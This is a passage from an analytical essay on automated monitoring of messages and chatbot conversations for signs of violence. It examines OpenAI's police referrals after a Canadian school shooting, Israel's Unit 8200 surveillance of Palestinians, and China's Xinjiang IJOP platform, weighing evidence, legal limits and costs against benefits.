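A phone call to the police might have prevented the shooting, as British Columbia argues in a lawsuit that says one call "could have prevented the tragedy", but this is far from certain. Police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look for guns again, or it might have gone into a file that nobody reopened, as happened with intelligence about the Manchester Arena bomber. Unlike in the Lee Rigby case, where the authorities did not see the revealing message in time, the software found the conversations and people read them, so whether the police were told depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold for calling them.

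### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks conversations for threats. Classifiers and reasoning models look for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation and surrounding ones, and look for any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which scores the risk against set criteria. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

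OpenAI's review stages closely resemble the proposal's, and staff time again limits how much can be reviewed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to read.

In other ways, a chatbot conversation is easier to monitor than a message to a friend. The company's computers have to read the text to answer it, so there is no end-to-end encryption to break. Users also tend to explain themselves to a chatbot, whereas two friends can write "same place as last time" without an analyst knowing what they mean. And a chatbot can refuse to help or try to calm the user down, while software that monitors messages can only block or report them.

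Reading chatbot conversations may also expose lone attackers whom message monitoring would miss, but it would not expose a group that plans over WhatsApp and never consults a chatbot. Success at reading chatbot conversations would therefore be weak evidence that reading private messages would work.

People can also avoid this monitoring more easily, by switching to another AI company or running a model on their own computer. To avoid universal message monitoring, they would have to stop writing to each other.

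### What followed in Canada

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. The ministers threatened to write new rules into two planned bills if the company did not change its practices, according to The Logic. Two days later O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the software's thresholds.

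She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible some months earlier. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff could judge the risk to be imminent. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. That raises the question of why nobody reviewed the old bans once the criteria changed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring each to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

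In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). The victims and their families sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and British Columbia filed its own suit in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's claim that the review team recommended telling the police and that management refused. No court had tested that claim when the province sued. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, gun laws and mental-health care.

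### What the companies publish

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, this rate is about one referral a year per million users, or 50 a year in a country of 50 million. That is far below the 730 false cases a year in the favourable example of message monitoring given earlier. But without data on outcomes, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the precision of its referrals.

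The company also does not publish how many conversations it flags or how many accounts it bans for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives other figures, including 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations in that period, up from 75 in the previous six months, and 28 emergency requests, up from 10. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said whether the reports will include bans or mistaken referrals.

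Anthropic publishes less than OpenAI about reporting users to police, and it has published no threshold for doing so. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports within six weeks, one of them about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

In Florida, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Officers checked on the woman and found that she had saved screenshots of his harassment. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He had also claimed to own several guns, which his lawyer denied, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).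 No one can know whether he would have killed her, but the referral exposed crimes he was committing against her.

The other case is less clear. Brazilian police arrested a farmer and accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The farmer's lawyer says his client is innocent and objects that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's side of the conversation.

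The sheriff's office in Florida also received only the user's messages, but it could compare them with the woman's screenshots. An investigator without such evidence needs the chatbot's replies, because they may show that the user was writing a story or that the chatbot was encouraging him. If ChatGPT did suggest fiction as a disguise to Van Rootselaar, the replies would matter even more.

Neither case involved terrorism. OpenAI looks for violence whatever the motive, so it avoids disputes over what counts as terrorism, such as the one about Palestine Action. If a state searched private messages this way, many of the extra reports would be about threats between partners and relatives. Some of those reports would save lives, but handling them would take time from officers looking for terrorists.

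### Where to set the threshold

In June 2025, Van Rootselaar's account was one of an unknown number that contained violent conversations, and most of the people who held those accounts presumably hurt nobody. Hers looks like an obvious one to report because people now know what she did.

Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violence, and ten of the owners later attack someone. The table compares three rules for when to tell the police. The 800 reports in the middle row match OpenAI's current rate, and the other numbers are invented.

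| Rule for telling the police | Accounts reported | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user mentions a target, a method and a time | 100 | 4 | 96 | 6 |
| Staff judge the risk flexibly | 800 | 7 | 793 | 3 |
| Every account banned for violence | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |

Moving from the first rule to the flexible rule means reporting about 230 more people for each additional attacker, and moving from the flexible rule to reporting everyone means reporting about 3,100 more. If an investigation is again as bad as losing a week of life, the harm per additional attacker is a little over four years for the first move and 59 years for the second. If the police stop half the attackers reported to them, and each would have killed one person with 45 years left to live, the benefit is 22.5 years per attacker. The flexible rule is then worth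 adopting, but reporting everyone is not. If the typical attacker would kill three people, reporting everyone would be worthwhile too.

The answer depends heavily on what the police do. For an innocent person, a polite visit is much less harmful than losing a week of life, while 54 days in a cell is much more harmful. OpenAI can choose whom to report, but it cannot control how the police respond in each country where it has users.

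### A duty to warn

People who want companies to report more often can point to an American rule for therapists. In 1969 a patient at a University of California clinic told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. British Columbia's argument is similar. OpenAI thought Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT alarming enough to ban her but warned nobody who might have been in danger.

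The comparison to a therapist fits the Florida case well because the man had identified his victim. It fits less well when a user describes violence in general. A therapist has also met the patient and is trained to make this kind of judgment. Six Pixels' *AI, Tragedy And The Big Surveillance Question* objects that OpenAI's employees are technologists asked to assess psychological risk across borders. OpenAI now consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, which partly answers the objection, but the experts still have only text to judge from.

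The main argument against such a duty is that people will stop confiding in anyone who might report them. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) warns that users may censor themselves and so hide the risks that most need attention. Therapy provides some evidence for this. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One comparison of states is not conclusive, but it suggests that a duty to warn can lead to some deaths even if it prevents others.

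Many ChatGPT users were furious to learn that OpenAI might report them (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). It is unknown how many have changed what they write. Some dangerous people will go on talking. The Florida man kept describing his plans for weeks although OpenAI's policy was public, and Van Rootselaar came back after a ban had shown her that the company was watching. Those who fall silent may include many people with violent thoughts but no plan, who would have benefited from a calming reply. OpenAI seems to accept this reasoning for suicide. Its *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

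### Disclosure without a warrant

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents. In an emergency, a company may give a conversation to the authorities without a judge's approval if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the company is also free not to disclose the conversation.

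The exception fits a user who says he will kill someone by the end of the month. It fits less well when someone describes violence but mentions no victim or date, so each time OpenAI loosens its threshold, the emergency becomes harder to demonstrate. Companies can also rely on users' consent, usually sought through privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether this is enough.

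The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, restricts the government but not private companies. A company can therefore read its users' conversations and give some of them to the FBI, while a detective would normally need a warrant to demand the same conversations. Courts have limited this arrangement by distinguishing a duty to report from a duty to search. American companies must report any child abuse material they find, but the law does not require them to look for it. If Congress ordered companies to search everyone's conversations, judges might treat the companies as government agents, and the searches could become unconstitutional.

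That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a government can get much of what it wants without passing a law. Canada's ministers obtained several commitments from OpenAI within two days of threatening to legislate. They had a good reason, but a government that wanted reports about protesters could use the same kind of pressure. De Mello Barreto warns that without clear legal limits, companies may hand over more than they should. A company may find it especially hard to refuse a government that is also its customer, and OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received, which is some evidence of restraint.

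De Mello Barreto suggests limits for a monitoring law. Software would look only for signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, and the police could not use what it found for anything else. Companies would delete the data after a fixed period, an independent board would check that the monitoring did not expand beyond its original purpose, and users could sue over improper access. These rules would make it much harder to turn the system against a government's critics. They would also have barred the referrals in Florida and Brazil, and probably any referral of Van Rootselaar, since none of these cases involved a catastrophic weapon. After a school shooting, few politicians would defend a rule that stopped a company from calling the police.

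## Israel's monitoring of Palestinian calls and texts

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, reportedly scans the texts that Palestinians in the West Bank send each other for signs of violence and scores every text for danger. Apart from China's system in Xinjiang, no known programme comes closer to universal message monitoring. The main difference from the proposal is that these Palestinians live under military occupation and cannot vote in Israel's elections, whereas a democracy that adopted the proposal would be monitoring its own voters.

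### Scoring texts and storing calls

Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The investigation traces the system to 2015, when young Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of lone attacks. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, responded by "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer quoted in The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*.

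One result was a system called "noisy message", which scans all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rates each one by whether it contains suspicious words. It can pick out people who mention weapons or talk about wanting to die. The army was still using it in August 2025. By this description, it is closer to the keyword searches that Schneier calls coarse than to a language model.

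Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021 and set out to collect phone calls on the same scale. Israel could already intercept them because it controls the Palestinian phone networks. But the unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. In late 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and in 2022 the unit began storing the calls of millions of people on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It usually keeps them for about a month, so officers can listen to calls a person made before coming under suspicion.

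Officers in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". That would be nearly five calls a day for each of the roughly five million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, including babies, so it is probably a peak or a slogan. Leaked Microsoft files, a firmer measure, show that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. That is equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may belong to other units. At the OpenAI price used earlier, transcribing that much audio would cost about $54 million.

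### A language model for spoken Arabic

Unit 8200 has also trained a large language model on intercepted conversations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* quotes a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader. He recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, his colleagues hoped AI agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be".

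The models then available could handle formal Arabic but not the dialects people speak, so the army gathered all the Arabic data it could. One source put the training text at 100 billion words. Another explained that a call in which someone tells a friend to come outside has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training. An agency building such a model therefore has a reason to keep innocent conversations, whereas French law requires French intelligence agencies to delete them at once.

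In March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had begun using the model. The army was already using smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and find people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Many Palestinians are angry about the occupation and never attack anyone, so software that looks for anger will flag many harmless people.

### What the claims rest on

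| Claim | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores West Bank texts | Unnamed intelligence sources | The army did not address it specifically |
| The army stored a population's calls on Azure | Unnamed sources and leaked Microsoft files | The army denied working with Microsoft on data storage; Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report |
| The army trained a language model on intercepted conversations | Three unnamed sources and a public lecture | The army declined to discuss details |
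| The monitoring prevented attacks | Unnamed sources, who gave no examples | The army said its aim was to counter terrorism |
| Officers used intercepts for arrests, blackmail and air strikes | Unnamed sources and, for blackmail, earlier testimony by former soldiers | The army said it followed international law |

The leaked files suggest that Microsoft's engineers expected to store raw intelligence, including audio. The claim that this audio contained a whole population's calls comes from the sources. The army's denial is still hard to believe, because Microsoft later found in its own records that the defence ministry had been using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

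### Attacks prevented

Several sources insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives, but the reports don't identify any attack it stopped or give a total. One officer said it was reassuring to hear someone say "I want to become a martyr" and know the system had picked it up. The officer's account is evidence that the software can detect a phrase, but not that the speaker would have attacked anyone.

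In 2017 Nadav Argaman, then head of Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, said the agency had identified more than 2,000 potential lone attackers since the start of 2016, partly thanks to technology. These were people the agency considered dangerous, and nobody knows how many of them would have attacked.

The monitoring plausibly stopped some attacks. Political violence is far more common in the West Bank than in Britain, so the software has more to find and a larger share of its flags should be right. However, Sariel wrote in a 2021 book that an attacker sometimes does not know even a day beforehand that he will attack. Messages cannot reveal a plan that does not exist yet. The software then has to predict from people's moods and opinions who might become violent, which is much harder than spotting a plan.

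### Why Israel missed the attack of 7 October

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, which ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which about 1,200 people were killed and about 250 kidnapped. The attack happened next to one of the most closely monitored populations in the world, but it was an imperfect test of message scoring because the reports describe "noisy message" as a West Bank system. The call archive also concentrated on the West Bank at first, and a source told +972 Magazine that enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls grew after the attack. The attack is better evidence of how an army uses intelligence it already has.

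Israeli military intelligence learned of an early version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and obtained a detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and did not expect an attack soon. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says nobody told him about it until after the attack. Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them, a sergeant in Unit 8200 known as "V", warned senior officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" in an email reproduced by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

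A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's own investigations and reported in November 2025. In a summary quoted in *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’* (Lappin, 2025), the panel concluded that the intelligence in hand "could and should have led to an alert", and rejected the idea that the surprise came from a lack of information.

Israel also failed to collect some of the intelligence it needed. Hamas came close to launching the plan in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023, and Israeli intelligence did not notice either time. An earlier army inquiry found a "broad failure in intelligence gathering and research", according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). These gaps resulted partly from bad judgement, because officers who thought rockets were the main threat from Gaza devoted most of their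 intelligence resources to rockets.

An AI without the officers' assumptions might have connected the plan with Hamas's exercises, but its alert would have gone to the same senior officers who did not act when V made that connection. Even the "red teams" that the army set up shortly before the attack to challenge its assumptions largely agreed with the prevailing view.

Technology may have made the failure worse. Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled "Jericho Wall", said he was shocked that serious people in the units believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic speakers who understood the culture (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)). In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) also blames trusting technology more than cultural understanding. Today's models interpret speech much better than the software of 2023. But if an agency pays for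 monitoring by cutting its human experts, the attacks those experts would have prevented must be subtracted from B.

These army reviews did not examine the politicians' part in the failure. In November 2026 the new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill creating a state commission of inquiry, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had long opposed, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The bill must pass three more rounds of voting.

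### Arrests, blackmail and air strikes

The sources were more specific about other uses of the intercepts. One intelligence officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". He said almost nobody in the occupied territories was "clean" any more, given what intelligence had on them. Another source said a commander might simply want 100 arrests a month in his area.

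Under administrative detention, the army can imprison a Palestinian for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose. Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone. Better software would not necessarily reduce wrongful arrests under this system, because a commander looking for grounds to detain someone can also use accurate information.

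Sources also said that some in the unit claimed officers had used the archive for blackmail. This fits older testimony from former Unit 8200 soldiers, who said they had monitored civilians with no militant connections to learn about debts, illnesses and sexual orientation that Israel could use to pressure them. A source who had followed the army's language models said the models could also help track human rights activists and Palestinian building work. The monitoring began as a response to knife attacks, so these uses are mission creep. The source thought such expansion would be easy, saying that with so much data "you can direct it toward any purpose you choose".

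Three sources said officers used the stored calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Before striking someone in a crowded area, they would examine the calls of people nearby. That could help spare civilians, but sources said officers also used the archive to find targets.

A separate system, Lavender, reportedly scored people in Gaza from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using information that included intercepted calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises reports that Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people and that staff often spent about 20 seconds checking each one. The army denies that it was an automated kill list and says such systems only assist analysts.

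+972 Magazine reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that means one in ten of the people it flagged were not militants, its precision was 90%, compared with 10% in the favourable example of message monitoring given earlier. It would still have wrongly marked 3,700 people as militants. Even very high precision does not keep F low when a flag may lead to an air strike.

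### Microsoft's withdrawal

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service. After the Guardian's August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry.

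Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the investigators examined only the company's business records, not the army's data. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior managers also worried that some employees in Israel had not told headquarters everything they knew. A cloud company can ban mass surveillance in its contracts but may depend on leaks to learn that a customer is doing it.

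The withdrawal probably did little to stop the monitoring. Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost no capability. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Berger argues that technology companies can be an important check where courts and internal watchdogs defer to the security services. This check works only if the customer has no other supplier.

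The inquiry ended in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises a way for staff to report concerns anonymously and stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies. Microsoft still sells other services to the ministry.

### Monitoring voters instead

Even before the software existed, Palestinians in the West Bank could not vote out the government that monitors them. They can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but it often defers to the army on security. The case is therefore weak evidence about Δp, the amount by which monitoring makes tyranny more likely. It is better evidence about L, because it shows how much more control rulers can gain by monitoring people who cannot remove them.

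Some of the abuses would be much harder in a working democracy. A British police commander who wanted 100 arrests a month would soon have to justify them to judges. But blackmail doesn't need a court's cooperation, and it could work on a member of parliament or a judge as well as on a villager. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him a tape with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

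Israel set up the project quickly because it already had access to the phone networks and needed only months to obtain the storage it lacked. Its experience may weaken one argument against building a monitoring system, that without one a future autocrat would need years to gain access to everyone's messages. Most democracies require phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, so a future autocrat might also be able to collect ordinary calls and texts sooner than that. End-to-end encrypted messages would be much harder to collect.

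Israel has also used a counter-terrorism system on its own citizens. In March 2020 the government let Shin Bet use its secret database of phone metadata to trace people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Israelis challenged this in court, and within six weeks the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could continue only if parliament passed a law authorizing it. Parliament passed one, and in 2021 the court restricted the tracking mainly to infected people who refused to cooperate with contact tracers.

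## Xinjiang: counter-terrorism data used to control a population

Israel's Supreme Court and parliament restricted the tracking of Israeli citizens. Nobody outside the Communist Party could do the same in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The police there built a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in the name of fighting terrorism, and officials used it to choose people for detention camps. Unlike universal message monitoring, the platform relied mostly on people's movements, contacts and habits, and less on what they wrote to each other. China was also a dictatorship long before the platform existed.

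### The attacks and the crackdown

China had a real terrorism problem. In October 2013 three people from Xinjiang drove a car into a crowd near Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing two tourists and themselves. The following March, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in the south-west. In May, attackers with explosives killed 39 at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The government responded that month with its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

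The campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo took over as the region's party secretary in August 2016. Officials began sending large numbers of Turkic Muslims to "political education" camps without trial. Ordinary arrests also rose. According to official figures cited by Human Rights Watch (2021), Xinjiang accounted for nearly 21% of China's arrests in 2017 but only 1.5% of its population.

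### What the platform flagged

The best account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the app that police and other officials used to communicate with the platform, and a German security company reverse-engineered it. They could see the instructions officers received through the app, but not how the central system analysed its data.

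The platform linked people's identity numbers to data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and home visits by officials. Devices at some checkpoints secretly collected identifying numbers from phones. When the platform detected something unusual, it sent an officer an "investigative mission".

| What the platform flagged | What the officer had to find out |
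|---|---|
| A phone it could no longer track | Why the phone had gone "off-grid" |
| A driver buying petrol for someone else's car | Whether the driver had borrowed, rented or bought it |
| Unusual electricity use | Whether the household had new appliances, or tools with no domestic use |
| A stay abroad "for too long" | The reason for the trip and the person's contacts there |
| A relative with a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |

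The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. One covered people who knew how to weld and make explosives, which has some connection to terrorism, but others covered people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", people who had stopped using a smartphone and people who seldom used their front door.

Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Skype. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and she sent a receipt for the phone, but the authorities soon took him to a camp. The authorities treated anyone who had an app the state could not read as a suspect. This policy probably deters some plotters, but nearly everyone it catches is innocent.

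Police also searched the contents of phones. In 2023 the organisation reported that police in Urumqi had checked 1.2 million phones against a list of about 50,000 supposedly violent or terrorist files. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, but 57% of the matching files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings of the Quran. Like scanners that look for known images of child abuse, this method depends on what is on the list, so even accurate matching will flag people for their prayers if the list includes them.

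Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. France's terrorism algorithms are also lists of instructions, so simple software can be either tightly limited or very dangerous. Which behaviour the authorities call suspicious and what they can do to a suspect matter more than how complex the software is.

### From a flag to a camp

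After questioning someone, the officer recorded the answers and marked whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could get instructions from the app to collect information about a person, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. Officials could then send people to the camps, apparently without involving a prosecutor or court.

According to a Chinese police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In Germany's airline screening, only about 5% of flags led to any recorded measure against a person. Both systems had human reviewers, but those in Xinjiang had strong reasons to detain people.

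Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) includes testimony about those reasons from an official who had worked with the platform. The official said that they first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or joined riots. Then "there were quotas for arrests in all the locales", so they picked people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, exhausted officials suggested innocent answers so that they could close each case. The account comes from one anonymous witness, but it shows how reviewers can both accuse innocent people and clear people without properly investigating them.

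The same publication analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 Uyghurs detained in one part of Aksu prefecture between 2016 and 2018, apparently after the platform had flagged them. The spreadsheet came from an anonymous source, but Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Human Rights Watch gives no exact share but concludes that the "vast majority" were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Some others had broken Chinese rules, for example by marrying too young or studying the Quran without permission.

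Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but they did not allege that any of these people had committed, supported or planned violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of a relative. The rest, around 2% of all detainees or some 40 people, were listed for downloading or sharing forbidden material themselves. The entries are short and may leave things out, but none describes a plot that the platform uncovered.

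Officials then also used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. By 2020 the company behind the platform had a contract worth nearly $43 million for a similar system in the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims.

### The detentions and the end of the attacks

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people the camps held. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to one million, or one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. In 2019 the researcher Adrian Zenz estimated up to 1.8 million, and a Pentagon official said the number might be close to three million. These totals involve a lot of extrapolation, but the evidence for individual places is stronger. Leaked police files from Konasheher county, which journalists published in 2022, indicate that more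 than 12% of adults from ethnic minorities there were in camps or prisons.

The UN human rights office concluded in an August 2022 assessment that officials had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It did not settle on a total number of detainees. China dismissed the assessment as disinformation. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills, and says every trainee had graduated by the end of 2019.

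China also says the policy worked. In March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. That figure shows little, because Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can be an offence. In August 2019 the government said there had been no terrorist attack for nearly three years, which is hard to reconcile with a knife attack in Pishan county in February 2017, in which three men killed five people. Still, attacks on the scale of 2014 appear to have stopped.

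It is impossible to work out how much of any reduction in attacks was due to the platform, because the state introduced it alongside new police stations on street corners, checkpoints, passport restrictions and the camps. In some places the state locked up a tenth of the adults, who probably included a few future attackers, and it could have done this with any software.

Even if the whole campaign is credited with preventing deaths, the harm far exceeds the benefit. Suppose it prevented 300 deaths a year, nearly three times the number of victims in the three deadliest attacks of 2014, and did so for three years. At 45 years of life per death prevented, that is about 40,000 years saved. If a million people each spent a year in a camp, and that was as bad as losing six months of life, the loss is equivalent to 500,000 years, about twelve times the number saved.

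### How surveillance helps a regime last

Dictators have trouble finding their opponents because people hide what they think. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to spend money on everyone, for instance on welfare, to keep moderate critics from joining the radicals who organise protests. Surveillance helps the government find the organisers before a protest begins. It can then arrest a few people instead of provoking a wider backlash with mass repression, and it has less reason to buy everyone else's support.

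Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a national police project that China introduced in different places at different times. Xu compared how counties changed after completing a system with how others changed over the same period. Counties that had the early databases and tracking systems by 2005 went on to spend 4% to 12% more on public security, depending on the statistical model, while their welfare spending grew less. Part of the extra security spending may have paid for running the new systems.

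The figures for political prisoners are better evidence. In about 660 counties that piloted a later network of street cameras, the authorities imprisoned roughly 0.1 more activists per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Excluding Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing did not remove the increase, but halved it in one of the two main models. The gap between pilot and other counties had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most activists or the rest had learned to hide.

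Surveillance can also protect a regime by making people afraid to confide in each other, because people who cannot discuss their grievances find it very hard to organise. East Germany relied on informers for this, but Xinjiang's platform could make someone a suspect just for having the wrong relative or contact. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours.

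Surveillance does not always make a regime safer. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear, but where citizens have access to public information, it can also encourage dissent by giving them a chance to coordinate. Such dissent is more likely in a country with some independent media than in Xinjiang.

### Did the tools cause the repression?

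*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether unrest in China leads local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases affect unrest. It used 9,267 reports of protests, demands and political threats from 2014 to 2020, along with records of the purchases. More unrest in one quarter led the police to buy more of the technology in the next. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in unrest went with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases increased only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem mostly to have been reacting to it.

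It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that police use, rather than local wealth or competence, weakened the effect.

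The result for facial recognition alone is fairly weak statistically, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They also found that firms produced about 49% more software within two years of their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, and became more likely to export. Police purchases of tools for repression therefore helped fund the development of better ones.

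The Communist Party had ruled Xinjiang as a dictatorship for decades before it built the platform, and the mass detentions followed a political decision and a change of leader. The detentions also required many people, including some 200,000 officials whom the authorities sent to visit and watch households. Stalin's police met their arrest quotas in 1937 using paper files, so Chen could probably have filled the camps without an app. But Xu's results suggest that surveillance adds to repression even when the regime stays the same. In Xinjiang, it let officials investigate people for phone calls and petrol purchases that no human informer would have noticed.

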